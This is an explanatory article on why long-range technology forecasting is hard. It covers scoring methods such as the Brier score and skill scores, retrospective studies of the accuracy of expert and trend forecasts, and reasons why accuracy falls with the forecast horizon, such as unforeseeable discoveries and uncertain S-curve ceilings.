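# Forecasting a fast-moving technology: why long-range prediction is hard and what can still be said usefully

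## What is a technology forecast, and how is it scored?

Technology forecasting is the practice of estimating which machines and techniques people will be able to develop, when they will be able to do so, how well the results will work, how much they will cost, and what effects their use will have. It became a structured discipline after the Second World War. In 1945 a committee under the engineer Theodore von Kármán surveyed future military technology for the US Army Air Forces, and over the next two decades the RAND Corporation, a research institute created to assist the Air Force, developed methods for questioning experts. Private firms adopted the practice in the 1960s and 1970s. Anyone who plans a weapon, a school system or a city district for use decades from now relies on such a forecast, even if nobody writes it down. The forecast horizon is the time between making a forecast and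 the date it is about. A long-range forecast has a horizon of ten years or more.

### Five things people forecast

The National Research Council's definition of a technology forecast, in *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010), covers a technology's invention, timing, performance and speed of spread. It leaves out the technology's effects on society, which people also forecast. Expert forecasts of computer automation from the early 1960s show how these questions differ. For *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, a RAND study, Gordon and Helmer (1964) surveyed 82 experts in six panels, one of which dealt with automation. Each panel answered four rounds of questionnaires and saw a summary of its own answers between rounds.

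Feasibility is whether anyone can build a technology at all, and arrival is when someone will. The automation panel considered a machine that understands standard IQ tests and scores above 150. The median expert gave it an even chance of existing by 1990, and half the panel gave years between 1984 and 2000.

Cost and performance change gradually, so forecasts of them predict a number or a curve rather than an event. Gordon and Helmer asked few questions of this kind. A familiar example is Moore's law, which uses the past rate of improvement in computer processing power as a guide to the future rate. A performance curve shows how a technology's cost or performance changes over time or with cumulative production.

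Adoption means how many people use a technology once it exists. The experts' middle estimate for when management would widely use automatic decision-making in industrial and national planning was 1979. As for the effect on society, a third of the automation panel expected social upheaval, while the majority thought countermeasures would prevent severe disruption. Retraining and creating new kinds of jobs were near the top of their list of countermeasures.

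A forecaster can be right on one of these kinds of forecast and badly wrong on another. Gordon and Helmer's population panel agreed much more closely on when simple birth control would be available than on how far people would accept it. Some kinds are also easier to settle than others. One working machine proves feasibility, but adoption is spread over time, and Gordon and Helmer conceded that they had sometimes asked for a specific date for something that could only happen gradually.

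### A date, a checkable outcome and a probability

*The Limits to Growth* (1972), which Donella Meadows and colleagues wrote for the Club of Rome, forecast that carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would reach 380 parts per million (ppm) by the year 2000, a figure from a 1971 paper by Lester Machta. Anyone can check this forecast because it gives a quantity, a level and a year, and the observatory at Mauna Loa in Hawaii had been measuring that quantity since 1958. The observatory's average for 2000 was about 370 ppm, so the forecast was roughly 10 ppm too high. Much of the book cannot be checked this way, and Meadows and colleagues did not intend it to be. They wrote that the graphs from their world model "are not exact predictions" for any particular year.

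Now take an item from Gordon and Helmer's panel on scientific breakthroughs, which reads in full: "Reliable weather forecasts." Each expert spread probabilities over a series of future periods, and Gordon and Helmer worked out the year by which that expert gave the item an even chance. The median was 1975, and the middle half of the answers ran from 1972 to 1988. So the item had dates and it had probabilities. What it lacked was an outcome. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, a review for the grantmaker then named Open Philanthropy, asks what accuracy would count as "reliable", and nothing in the item answers that. (Muehlhauser's list gives the forecast as reliable forecasts being in use "between 1972 and 1988". That is a different claim, since those years mark the spread of the experts' even-chance dates and not a window in which they expected the event.)

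Gordon and Helmer thought that perhaps a majority of their questions were ambiguous, but explained that precise wording tends to read like a legal document and put respondents off. They did reword one question during the study. The automation panel had first considered machines becoming the most significant intelligence on earth, and the answers ranged as far as "never". Gordon and Helmer replaced this with the IQ score above 150, and the middle half of the answers then ran from 1985 to 2025. After they added a note on what "comprehends" meant, that range narrowed to 1984 to 2000. They did not present this as a general pattern, and the experts had also seen each other's answers in the meantime. The closer agreement did not make the forecast accurate, since no such machine existed by 2000, but the reworded question could be marked right or wrong. When Gordon and Helmer then summed up the world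 of 2000, they left out the threshold and wrote of "sophisticated, high-IQ machines", a phrase Muehlhauser lists among the forecasts too vague to judge.

Even a precisely worded forecast can be hard to score if nobody measured the outcome at the right time. One forecast from 1980 was that 400 cities would have more than a million inhabitants in 2000. Researchers who tried to check it found two sources, but neither had figures for 2000, so they had to guess from the surrounding years.

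The carbon dioxide forecast came without a probability, and a forecaster's record is hard to judge without one. Muehlhauser points out that if half of someone's predictions come true, that is a fine record if they claimed 50% confidence and a terrible one if they claimed 90%. Words like "possibly" and "likely" do not help, because people use them for very different degrees of confidence. A date also means little without a probability. Gordon and Helmer asked three of their panels for the year by which an event had an even chance of happening and the year by which it was 90% likely, and the 90% year was typically 1.8 times as far off. On that pattern, an expert who gave something an even chance of happening within 10 years would give it a 90% chance within 18.

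### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

A single probability forecast is very hard to score. If a forecaster gives an event a 70% chance and it doesn't happen, the 70% may still have been right. Scoring therefore has to cover a set of forecasts, and most of the tools for it come from meteorology, where forecasters can check their predictions against the weather every day.

Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. About 70% of the events given a 70% probability should happen. Discrimination is how well a forecaster gives higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. A forecaster can be good at either one without being good at the other.

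The Brier score reflects both. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability p and the outcome o, where o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (p − o)²

A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Suppose that in 1964 two forecasters, Ana and Ben, had assigned probabilities to four items adapted from the automation panel's list, all for the year 2000.

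| By 2000 | Happened? | Ana | Ben | Ana's squared gap | Ben's squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shops check credit through a direct link to banks | Yes | 50% | 80% | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| Computers look up legal information | Yes | 50% | 80% | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| A machine scores above 150 on IQ tests | No | 50% | 20% | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| A universal language grows out of automated communication | No | 50% | 20% | 0.25 | 0.04 |
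| Brier score | | | | 0.25 | 0.04 |

Ana is perfectly calibrated, because she said 50% four times and two of the four events happened. But her forecasts are useless, since she could have given them without reading the questions. Ben is less well calibrated. Everything he put at 80% happened and nothing he put at 20% did, so he was too cautious, though four questions are far too few to judge a real person. His score is still much better than Ana's because he gave higher probabilities to the events that happened than to those that didn't.

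The statistician Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that the score equals a penalty for miscalibration, minus a credit for resolution, plus a term for how uncertain the events were to begin with. Resolution is closely related to discrimination and measures how much the outcomes differ between groups of events that got different forecasts. Pohle (2020), in *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle*, describes calibration as a lack of systematic mistakes and resolution as high information content. In Murphy's decomposition, Ana's 0.25 is 0 − 0 + 0.25, and Ben's 0.04 is 0.04 − 0.25 + 0.25. Ben's credit for resolution (0.25) is much larger than his penalty for being too cautious (0.04).

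The squaring has a purpose. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score that would not tempt weather forecasters to say something other than what they believed. Let a forecaster believe that an event has probability q but state p. The expected penalty works out as

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

and this is smallest when p equals q. A person who believes 70% and says so expects a penalty of 0.21; the same person claiming certainty expects 0.30. Statisticians describe a score with this property as proper. False certainty is expensive in practice too. If Ben had answered 100%, 100%, 100% and 0%, the one miss would have taken his score to 0.25, level with Ana's.

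Brier also tabulated 85 real forecasts of rain. It rained about 7% of the time when the stated chance was below 20%, and only half the time when the stated chance was 80% or more. The forecasters could tell wet periods from dry ones, but their numbers were much too high, and Brier advised adjusting the scale. This is easy for anyone with a long record of checked forecasts. Long-range forecasters seldom have one, so they may be miscalibrated for a whole career without finding out.

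### Why a score needs a baseline

Whether a score of 0.04 is good depends on the questions. Suppose that one proposed invention in fifty succeeds. Someone who answers 0% every time will score 0.02, half of Ben's 0.04, without knowing anything about the inventions. The forecast-verification guide from CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research body, notes that the rarer an event is, the easier it is to get a good Brier score without real skill. NOAA, the US ocean and atmosphere agency, warns for a related reason against comparing Brier scores across different samples. Good calibration is just as easy to achieve without skill. In Muehlhauser's example, a forecaster builds an impressive record by repeatedly giving a fair coin a 50% chance of heads.

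The remedy is a baseline forecast, a simple rule that a forecaster ought to beat on the same questions. Meteorologists mostly use "no change from the latest observation" or the long-run average. They then report a skill score:

skill = 1 − (forecaster's Brier score ÷ baseline's Brier score)

A skill of 1 is perfect, 0 means no better than the rule, and a negative number means worse. With "always say 50%" as the rule, Ben's skill is 0.84 and Ana's is zero. Brier's own illustration used ten rain forecasts, with rain on three of the ten occasions. The forecaster scored 0.19 and a flat 30% every time would have scored 0.42, which gives a skill of 0.55. (Brier added up the errors for "rain" and for "no rain", so these scores are twice what the modern formula gives. The skill comes out the same.)

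When the answer options cover every possibility, random guessing can serve as the baseline for judging a forecast. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who ran long studies of expert political forecasts, set questions like this to compare the experts with what Muehlhauser's review calls a "dart-throwing chimp". For technologies that improve year after year, random guessing and predicting "no change" are both too easy to beat, so predicting that the trend continues is a fairer baseline.

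Machta's carbon dioxide forecast of 380 ppm for 2000 was about 10 ppm too high, an error that looks small until it is compared with that of a straight-line extrapolation. The Mauna Loa average for 1971 was about 326 ppm, and *The Limits to Growth* put the rise at the time at about 1.5 ppm a year. Another 29 years at that pace gives 369.5 ppm, almost exactly what the observatory measured. Machta's calculation was less accurate even though it accounted for exchanges of carbon between air, oceans and living things, but one case proves little about the two methods.

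A forecast can also be accurate but of little use. CAWCR gives the example of forecasting clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, which is nearly always right. The National Research Council would judge a forecast by whether people make better decisions with it than they would have without it. That seems the right test for a planner, but it is harder to apply than a Brier score because nobody observes the decisions people would otherwise have made.

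### Terms for past cases, forecasters and AI

A reference class is a set of past cases judged similar enough to the present one to learn from, and a base rate is how often some outcome occurred in that set. Somebody wondering in 1964 how fast computers would spread through offices could have listed earlier office machines, such as the typewriter and the telephone, and counted how many had become common within fifteen years. Starting from such a count is called the outside view, while reasoning from the details of the case, such as the price of computers or the attitude of managers, is called the inside view. The outside view depends heavily on which cases go into the set, and people can reasonably disagree about which ones belong.

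A superforecaster is someone with a record of top accuracy in forecasting tournaments. Most questions in those tournaments resolve within about a year, and most forecasts in Tetlock's Good Judgment Project covered events only one to six months ahead.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does nearly all cognitive work at least as well as people. Forecasters define the threshold differently, so two dates for AGI may refer to different events, just as "the most significant intelligence on earth" and "an IQ score above 150" did. Transformative AI is AI that changes society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. AGI is defined by what machines can do and transformative AI by how their use changes the world, so a forecaster could expect many years between the two without contradiction.

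## How accurate have forecasts made ten or more years ahead been?

Published hit rates for long-range forecasts range from 14% to 76%. Much of that gap comes from differences in what researchers counted as a hit and which old forecasts they checked, so the figures mean little without those details.

### Trends, models, scenarios and experts

*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018), a study funded by Open Philanthropy, covers 769 forecasts from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000, on subjects from population and energy to spacecraft. The analysts could establish what had happened for 435 of them. A few of the others were too vague to assess, and for the rest the analysts ran out of time or could not find good enough data.

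A forecast counted as a hit if the event happened within 30% of the forecast horizon on either side of the predicted date. A 1990 forecast that something would happen in 2000 was a hit if it happened between 1997 and 2003. For a 30-year forecast, the margin was nine years each way. Where a document gave a range of dates, the event had to fall inside that range. A forecast was a miss if the event came too early, too late or never. By this rule, 152 of the 435 forecasts (35%) were hits.

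| Method | Hits | Forecasts checked | Hit rate | Origin of the forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extending a measured trend | 38 | 80 | 48% | One NASA report, two UN reports |
| Judging a trend without a formal calculation | 15 | 37 | 41% | One NASA report |
| Models | 41 | 109 | 38% | Five documents |
| Scenarios | 40 | 133 | 30% | Several documents |
| Expert opinion | 10 | 61 | 16% | The 1964 RAND report, for all but one |

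The table omits two methods with fewer than ten forecasts each. Mullins concludes from these figures that trend analysis is more accurate than expert opinion, and the gap between 48% and 16% is far too wide to be due to chance. But as the last column shows, 60 of the 61 expert forecasts come from Gordon and Helmer's RAND study, so the 16% measures the accuracy of one set of panels answering often vague questions, rather than of expert opinion in general. One forecast was that soldiers would have a lightweight rocket-type weapon by 1984. The analysts decided that this was the bazooka, which dates from 1942, and scored the forecast as 42 years off.

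The trend forecasts come from only three documents. A NASA report on space scored 68%, a UN report on urban and rural population scored 43%, and a UN report on agriculture scored 20%, close to the RAND experts' result. These scores vary so much that a different choice of documents could have changed the ranking of methods. Many technologies improve at a fairly steady pace, which is a reason to expect trend forecasts to do well, but this comparison can't establish that they do.

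The rule that counts early arrivals as misses also lowered the RAND experts' score. After Mullins set aside a few extreme cases, 58 expert forecasts remained. Nineteen of the predicted events eventually happened, ten of them inside the window. On average, the nineteen came about six years before the predicted date. A planner who only needed to know whether something would exist by a certain year would have counted some of the nine "misses" as correct.

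In Mullins's study, trends, models and scenarios had hit rates well above the 21% the study gives for an uninformed guess, but the experts' hit rate was below it. Mullins wrongly reports that experts beat guessing too. The study tested whether each method was significantly worse than guessing and, when the test did not show that it was, concluded that the method was better. In the appendix, which puts the extreme cases back in, the experts do significantly worse than guessing (p = 0.04).

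Economic forecasts were the least accurate of all the subjects, at 18%, compared with 37% for technology and 41% for population. But more than half of the economic forecasts came from scenario exercises, so it is also hard to separate the effect of the subject from the effect of the method.

### Does accuracy fall with the forecast horizon?

In Mullins's data it seems not to. The hit rate is almost the same at ten years as at thirty, and Mullins reports that no time frame was more accurate than another. But the window for a hit widens with the horizon, which makes a lucky hit more likely. Mullins's own model of a guess shows by how much. It treats the event as equally likely to happen in any of 59 years (the longest forecast, 36 years, plus the largest error, 23). For a forecast t years ahead, the window is 1 + 0.6t years wide, so

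chance of a lucky hit = (1 + 0.6t) ÷ 59

which is 12% for a ten-year forecast and 32% for a thirty-year one.

| Forecast horizon | Hits | Hit rate | Chance of a lucky hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 16 of 47 | 34% | 12% |
| 11 to 20 years | 42 of 128 | 33% | 13% to 22% |
| More than 20 years | 94 of 260 | 36% | 23% to 38% |

The forecasters did almost three times as well as guessing at ten years but barely better than guessing at thirty, so their skill fell even though their hit rate stayed flat. The exact numbers depend on the figure of 59 years, which is fairly arbitrary, but longer forecasts would be easier to get right by chance under any reasonable model of guessing.

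*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013), an earlier study that Mullins co-authored, compared nine attributes of forecasts and found that only the method and the horizon had a significant effect on accuracy. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, report that 38% to 39% of the study's forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, compared with 14% of those at eleven years or more. The longer forecasts did worse even though they were allowed larger errors, since the window for success was again 30% of the horizon either side of the predicted date.

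The two studies are compatible on whether accuracy falls as the horizon lengthens, because Mullins had no forecasts shorter than ten years and so could not have detected a drop between, say, five years and fifteen. They disagree about how accurate long-range forecasts are. Fye and colleagues excluded horizons above twenty years as outliers, so their 14% applies to roughly the same range in which Mullins found 33%. The non-technical subjects in Mullins's sample don't explain the gap, because its technology forecasts alone scored 37%. Open Philanthropy chose most of Mullins's documents partly for their analytical rigor, which may have raised the score, but nobody seems to have tested that.

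Fye and colleagues concluded in 2013 that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen and quantitative methods are best at predicting when. This did not hold up in Mullins's later sample, where only a third of the events experts predicted had happened at all, compared with two thirds of those predicted from measured trends. Given where the expert forecasts came from, this difference may again reflect only the RAND report.

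### Computers against everything else

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, probably the best-known work of professional futurism of its time. It listed one hundred technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight experts grade the list on a five-point scale whose top two grades were "Bingo" and "Okay". About 45% of the innovations received an average grade of "Okay" or better.

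About 80% of the forecasts in computers and communication passed, compared with fewer than half in the other fields. The top-rated forecasts were cheap high-capacity communication around the world, widespread business use of computers, satellite broadcasts straight to homes, and many uses for lasers. The lowest-rated were human hibernation (for hours or for months), mining with nuclear explosives, and inexpensive missile defense.

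Kott and Perconti found a similar split in forecasts of military technology. They searched publications from the 1990s for statements about the equipment of 2020 and collected 81 from five sources, including a war novel by a US Army intelligence officer. Ten senior Army scientists then judged whether each had come true. Forecasts about sensors, command systems, cyber and electronic warfare averaged 87% accuracy, while those about weapons, vehicles and protection averaged 65%. A gap this large is unlikely to arise by chance (p between 0.004 and 0.04, depending on how one treats half-right forecasts).

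Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than the rest, but could not explain the difference from their data. The same pattern therefore appears in three collections, which different people graded by different rules. Albright's explanation is that the long trends of rising capability and falling cost in computing were already visible in 1967. Kott and Perconti think the reasons are "far from obvious". Wording could explain part of the difference, since a forecast that some kind of sensor will exist is probably easier to satisfy than one that a laser will shoot down an aircraft. The accuracy of computing forecasts may also be a poor guide to that of AI forecasts, which have a separate record.

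### How much depends on the grader

Kott and Perconti's average grade across all 81 statements was 76%, more than five times the 14% that Fye and colleagues found for long horizons. The military forecasters may have been better, but they also faced a much easier test. A statement counted as entirely true if, by 2020, anyone in a technologically developed country had built the system and qualified it in tests, or offered it for sale, or put it into use, even experimentally. It did not matter how early this happened or whether any army had adopted the system. Graders could also give partial credit, although 71 of the 81 final grades were yes or no.

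Kott and Perconti left out statements that were too vague, which probably raised the score. They also removed hedges, changing "it is possible, if research goes well" to "will be available", which may have lowered it. When the graders disagreed, Kott and Perconti used the prevailing view instead of an average, giving extra weight to whoever knew the field best. They published the study in 2018, two years before the forecasts' target date of 2020.

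Some statements also contradicted others on the list. One source predicted that a combat aircraft would carry a laser able to destroy another aircraft, and another predicted that there would be no laser weapons on ground or air platforms. The list has a similar pair about electromagnetic guns. At most one statement in each pair can be right, so no single forecaster held all 81 views. The category containing these pairs, weapons for targets in direct view, had the lowest score, 50%.

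Kott and Perconti also give two higher figures, 81% for statements that were at least half right and 89% for statements that pointed to a promising and active direction of research. The second test is very generous, because a forecast of fusion power could have passed it in any recent decade. Their summary for the NATO Defense College, *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (2025), gives the accuracy as "76% or better", depending on the definition.

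| Study | Forecast horizon | What counted as right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fye and colleagues | 10 years or less | Event within 30% of the horizon | 38–39% |
| Fye and colleagues | 11 years or more | Event within 30% of the horizon | 14% |
| Mullins | 10 years or more | Event within 30% of the horizon | 35% |
| Albright | 33 years | Average grade of "Okay" or better | About 45% |
| Kott and Perconti | 20 to 30 years | System tested, on sale or in trial use by 2020 | 76% |

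All of these studies measure how many of a set of forecasts came true. None of them counts the important technologies that the forecasters failed to predict, so a forecaster could score 100% and still have missed the development that mattered most. Kott and Perconti call this a far more profound limitation than the difficulties of grading, and for an army it plainly is, since a country can lose a war to a weapon it did not expect.

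Kott and Perconti also describe a much smaller study that did include forecasts that something would not happen. In 1981 its forecasters predicted that nine of 18 possible developments in mental health care would occur and the other nine would not. Thirty years later, 13 of the 18 predictions were right. Tossing a coin for each would get at least 13 right about one time in twenty, so this is modest evidence of skill.

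### Did the forecasters know how much they knew?

Whether a 45% hit rate is good depends on how confident Kahn and Wiener were. They wrote that they would probably agree with "about 90-95 per cent" of the hundred estimates. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, considers two readings. Kahn and Wiener may have expected 90 to 95 of the innovations to arrive by 2000, or they may only have agreed that most of the items had "a great likelihood", which could mean a probability of anywhere from about 65% to 90% for each.

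Muehlhauser leans towards the first reading because the book has a second list, of 25 "less likely" possibilities, which Kahn and Wiener describe as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. That means odds between 1:5 and 5:1, or probabilities between 17% and 83%. If the hundred innovations were more likely than these, each must have had a probability above 83%.

The Brier score shows how costly such confidence would have been. If Kahn and Wiener gave every item 90% and 45% of them happened, their score was

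0.45 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.55 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.45

Even on the milder reading, which assigns 75% to each item, the forecasters would have scored 0.34, worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% every time. Muehlhauser concludes, with some reservations, that they were hugely overconfident. The book disclaims any attempt to predict particular aspects of the future, and nobody asked other experts in 1967 about the same hundred items.

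The best evidence on long-range forecasts stated as probabilities comes from politics. Tetlock's long study of expert political judgment included a few questions about events up to 25 years away, the last of which came due in 2022. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored these forecasts in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023). Thirteen forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997 estimated the probability that each of about twenty countries or groups would openly declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group did the same for forty possible border changes and secessions. The forecasters were specialists and well-educated generalists, and they worked quickly, spending about a minute per country on the nuclear questions.

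Tetlock and colleagues compared them with two baselines. One always said that nothing would change. The other gave every country the true frequency of change for the period, which nobody could have known in advance, so it was a hard baseline to beat. These are the Brier scores:

| Question and horizon | Always "no change" | True base rate | Generalists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
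| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

On forecasts 25 years ahead, both groups still beat both baselines. They were also well calibrated, with a miscalibration penalty of only 0.002 to 0.003, equivalent to being off by about five percentage points each time. Specialist knowledge improved forecasts about nuclear weapons but made no difference to those about borders.

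Forecasters' scores get worse over longer horizons, but so do the baseline scores, because more countries change in 25 years than in ten. Skill scores allow for this by comparing forecasts with a baseline, here the true base rate. Between ten and 25 years, the nuclear specialists' skill falls from about 0.67 to 0.50, and the border specialists' skill falls from about 0.36 to 0.12, which leaves them little advantage over the base rate. These figures are approximate because they come from rounded Brier scores.

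The picture is slightly different for discrimination, which here measures how often the forecasts gave a higher probability to a country that went nuclear than to one that did not. Guessing would score 50%. In *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a reply to three commentators, Tetlock and colleagues report that the nuclear specialists' score went from 98% at five years to 97% at 25, while the generalists' went from 93% to 89%. The score for forecasts about borders dropped from 86% to 75%. The specialists' average 25-year forecasts were 75% for India, 72% for North Korea and 71% for Pakistan, the three countries that did declare themselves nuclear powers. They gave Taiwan 1%, and their worst miss was Iran, at 52%.

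This is impressive, but it depends on three countries. To test how fragile the result was, Tetlock and colleagues rescored the forecasts as if Iran had gone nuclear, and the specialists' advantage grew slightly. When they also counted Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya as nuclear, it shrank but did not disappear. They concede that any predictability they found came from "posing easy questions in a placid period of history", and they had deliberately chosen things that change slowly. None of the forecasters had to predict when someone would invent something new. A country that built a bomb in 1998 was adopting an invention more than fifty years old.

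### How much can anyone learn from this record?

Muehlhauser went through most of this evidence for Open Philanthropy and came away disappointed. In the 2019 review, Muehlhauser gives seven reasons why the record of past exercises teaches so little:

1. Many forecasts are too vague to judge. Gordon and Helmer's "general immunization" by 2000 could mean a universal vaccine, a single shot against several diseases, or wide use of ordinary vaccines.
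2. Some precise forecasts are still hard to check. A 1967 forecast gave the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, but the two sources that Mullins's analysts found disagreed, and one of them started at age 15.
3. Forecasters rarely gave probabilities.
4. There is usually no baseline, and Muehlhauser does not find the random-guess models of Mullins and of Fye and colleagues convincing.
5. Forecasters had little reason to try hard. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody connected with even the most prominent exercises ever went back to check them.
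6. The studies can't show what made a forecast accurate, because nobody assigned methods to forecasters at random.
7. Past exercises may not resemble the forecasting that people do now. Open Philanthropy's staff, for instance, had often practiced calibration, but they wrote their questions quickly and seldom had base rates to start from.

The RAND report's weight in Mullins's results illustrates the sixth problem. The 25-year political forecasts, published after this review partly at Muehlhauser's urging, largely avoid the third and fourth problems but still have the seventh, at least for anyone who wants to forecast new technology.

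Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, took a more favorable view in a 2022 essay, *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*. He had a research firm score the non-fiction predictions of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. All three were famous for their stories, so they were not chosen because their predictions had come true. Asimov did well and Heinlein poorly. Karnofsky concluded that the record gives no good reason to dismiss long-range forecasting as hopeless. Kott (2019) goes further in *The Future of War Technology Whispers to Us From the Past*, and says that predictions of military technology up to 30 years ahead are right about 70% to 80% of the time.

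Kott's figure depends on the lenient test described above, so it is unsuitable for planning around a delivery date. Karnofsky's more modest point is harder to dismiss. Most inventions a person could imagine in 1967 did not arrive by 2000, so a list on which nearly half did arrive probably reflects some knowledge. We cannot tell how much without a baseline, because some of the developments predicted correctly, such as business use of computers, were already well under way when Kahn and Wiener wrote. Muehlhauser's objections mostly show that nobody has properly measured skill at long-range forecasting, which is not evidence that forecasters lack it.

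A few findings hold on either reading. The nuclear specialists beat a baseline that had the benefit of hindsight, so some people can foresee some things 25 years ahead. Accuracy falls as forecasts reach further ahead. Fye and colleagues and Tetlock and colleagues both found this, and Mullins's figures are consistent with it after allowing for the wider window. Forecasts about information technology have done better than forecasts about machines for transport, combat or medicine. A confident date ten or more years away deserves much less trust than its author gives it. Most long-range forecasts in Mullins's sample and in that of Fye and colleagues missed even with a margin on either side of 30% of the time to the predicted date, so a planner who sees "2045" in a report written in 2025 should expect the event to fall outside 2039 to 2051.

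## Why does technology become harder to predict the further ahead one looks?

Technology becomes harder to predict further ahead partly because unexpected events accumulate. Strikes, wars, budget cuts and lucky finds push a technology off its expected course every year, and more of these happen in twenty years than in two. The same is true of anything that drifts, but technology is also hard to predict for other reasons.

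Any explanation of why forecasts become less accurate further ahead must also account for the accuracy that remains. In 2015 Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner wrote that the accuracy of expert predictions had declined toward chance by five years out, and they blamed the "butterfly dynamics" of nonlinear systems, in which tiny differences grow into large ones. As *The epistemic challenge to longtermism* points out, accuracy in Tetlock's data falls toward chance but stays significantly above it. The nuclear specialists' 25-year forecasts also beat their baselines. So any argument that long-range forecasting is impossible either contains a mistake or applies more narrowly than it seems to.

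### Nobody can have a discovery before making it

In July 1937 a US government committee named thirteen inventions that "may soon be widely used", beginning with the mechanical cotton picker, air conditioning and plastics (Science News, *From the July 31, 1937, issue*, 1937). Seventeen months later, chemists in Berlin found that uranium atoms split when neutrons hit them, and by August 1945 two atomic bombs had destroyed two cities. The committee could not have given good reasons for expecting the Berlin discovery, because anyone who had those reasons would already have made it.

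The philosopher Karl Popper built a general argument on this point in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), a book against the idea that history follows laws. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* sets out the reasoning, which runs roughly as follows:

1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences human history.
2. No scientific predictor, human or otherwise, can predict its own future results.
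3. So no society can scientifically predict what it will come to know.
4. So no society can predict the future course of its history.

The last step of the argument goes too far, because if knowledge influences history without fully determining it, only the part of history that depends on new knowledge is unpredictable. That part grows as forecasts look further ahead. Next year's cars will rely almost entirely on what engineers already know, but cars forty years from now may depend on materials that nobody has made yet.

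The second premise is also narrow, since it rules out only knowing the content of a discovery in advance. People can often describe what an invention would do without knowing how it would work. The physicist Leo Szilard applied for a patent on a nuclear chain reaction in 1934, before anyone knew of an element that would sustain one. People can also forecast how fast a class of technologies will improve without foreseeing any particular improvement. In 1965, Gordon Moore extrapolated the number of components on a chip without knowing how engineers would fit them on. *FuturICT* (2011), a proposal for a large research program on social systems, describes Moore's law as one of the few global trends that allow long-term forecasts.

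Popper argued that a scientific law holds universally, but a trend lasts only as long as the conditions that produce it, so it cannot support an unconditional prediction. This is a good reason not to be certain that a trend will continue, but it doesn't rule out probabilistic forecasts, such as giving the trend a 70% chance of continuing.

### Early growth reveals little about the ceiling

Many technologies grow slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as they approach a limit. The usual model for this S-shape is the logistic curve, in which growth at any moment is

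growth = k × y × (1 − y/L)

where y is the current level, k is the initial growth rate and L is the ceiling. While y is small compared with L, the term in brackets is almost 1 and the curve is almost a pure exponential. If it starts at 1, its height at any later time is

y = L × E ÷ (L − 1 + E)

where E is the height that pure exponential growth would have reached by then. Now take two technologies with the same starting point and the same growth rate, one with a ceiling of 100 and the other with a ceiling of 1,000.

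| Pure exponential growth | Ceiling of 100 | Ceiling of 1,000 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 4% |
| 20 | 16.8 | 19.6 | 17% |
| 100 | 50 | 91 | 81% |
| 500 | 83 | 334 | 300% |

In the top row, a measurement error of 5% is enough to hide the difference between the two curves, yet one will end up ten times as high as the other. If the exponential doubles every two years, it reaches the top row in less than five years and the bottom row in about eighteen. A forecaster in year five could predict year six well and have almost no idea about year eighteen.

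Better measurement does not always help. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, describe S-curves that follow an exact exponential until they reach half their ceiling. Even infinitely many perfect measurements below that point would not be enough to work out the ceiling. Real cases can resemble this when a product's first buyers differ from everyone else, because their purchases then carry no information about how many others will eventually want it.

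Forecasts also tend to err by predicting that growth will level off too early and too low. According to *Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting methods, fitting programs tend to flatten the curve as early and as low as the procedure allows, and noisier data make this worse. Sandberg and colleagues likewise found that forecasters typically place the slowdown close to the present. A July 2020 paper predicted an eventual worldwide total of 14.12 million COVID-19 infections, but by September 2021 the count was at least ten times that.

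Oil is the best-known case. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that American production would peak around 1970 and world production between 1985 and 2000. American output did peak in 1970, though shale oil later took it above that level. World output kept rising past 2000, and forecasts of an imminent peak became more numerous. Forecasting is much easier once most of the data are in. *Forecasting Energy Needs with Logistics* (2024) estimates the total that the United States will ever produce by traditional methods to within 2.8% either way, with 95% confidence, but the data already cover 85% of the curve. The estimate also excludes shale, and new techniques of the sort that Popper thought unpredictable can raise total production above the limit for traditional methods.

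This is a serious problem when the curve is the only evidence. Sometimes the limit is known from other facts. For example, no more than 100% of households can own a refrigerator, and physics limits the efficiency of an engine. The problem is greatest for open-ended measures such as speed or computing power, where the limit may be far off or unknown.

### Early luck can decide between rivals

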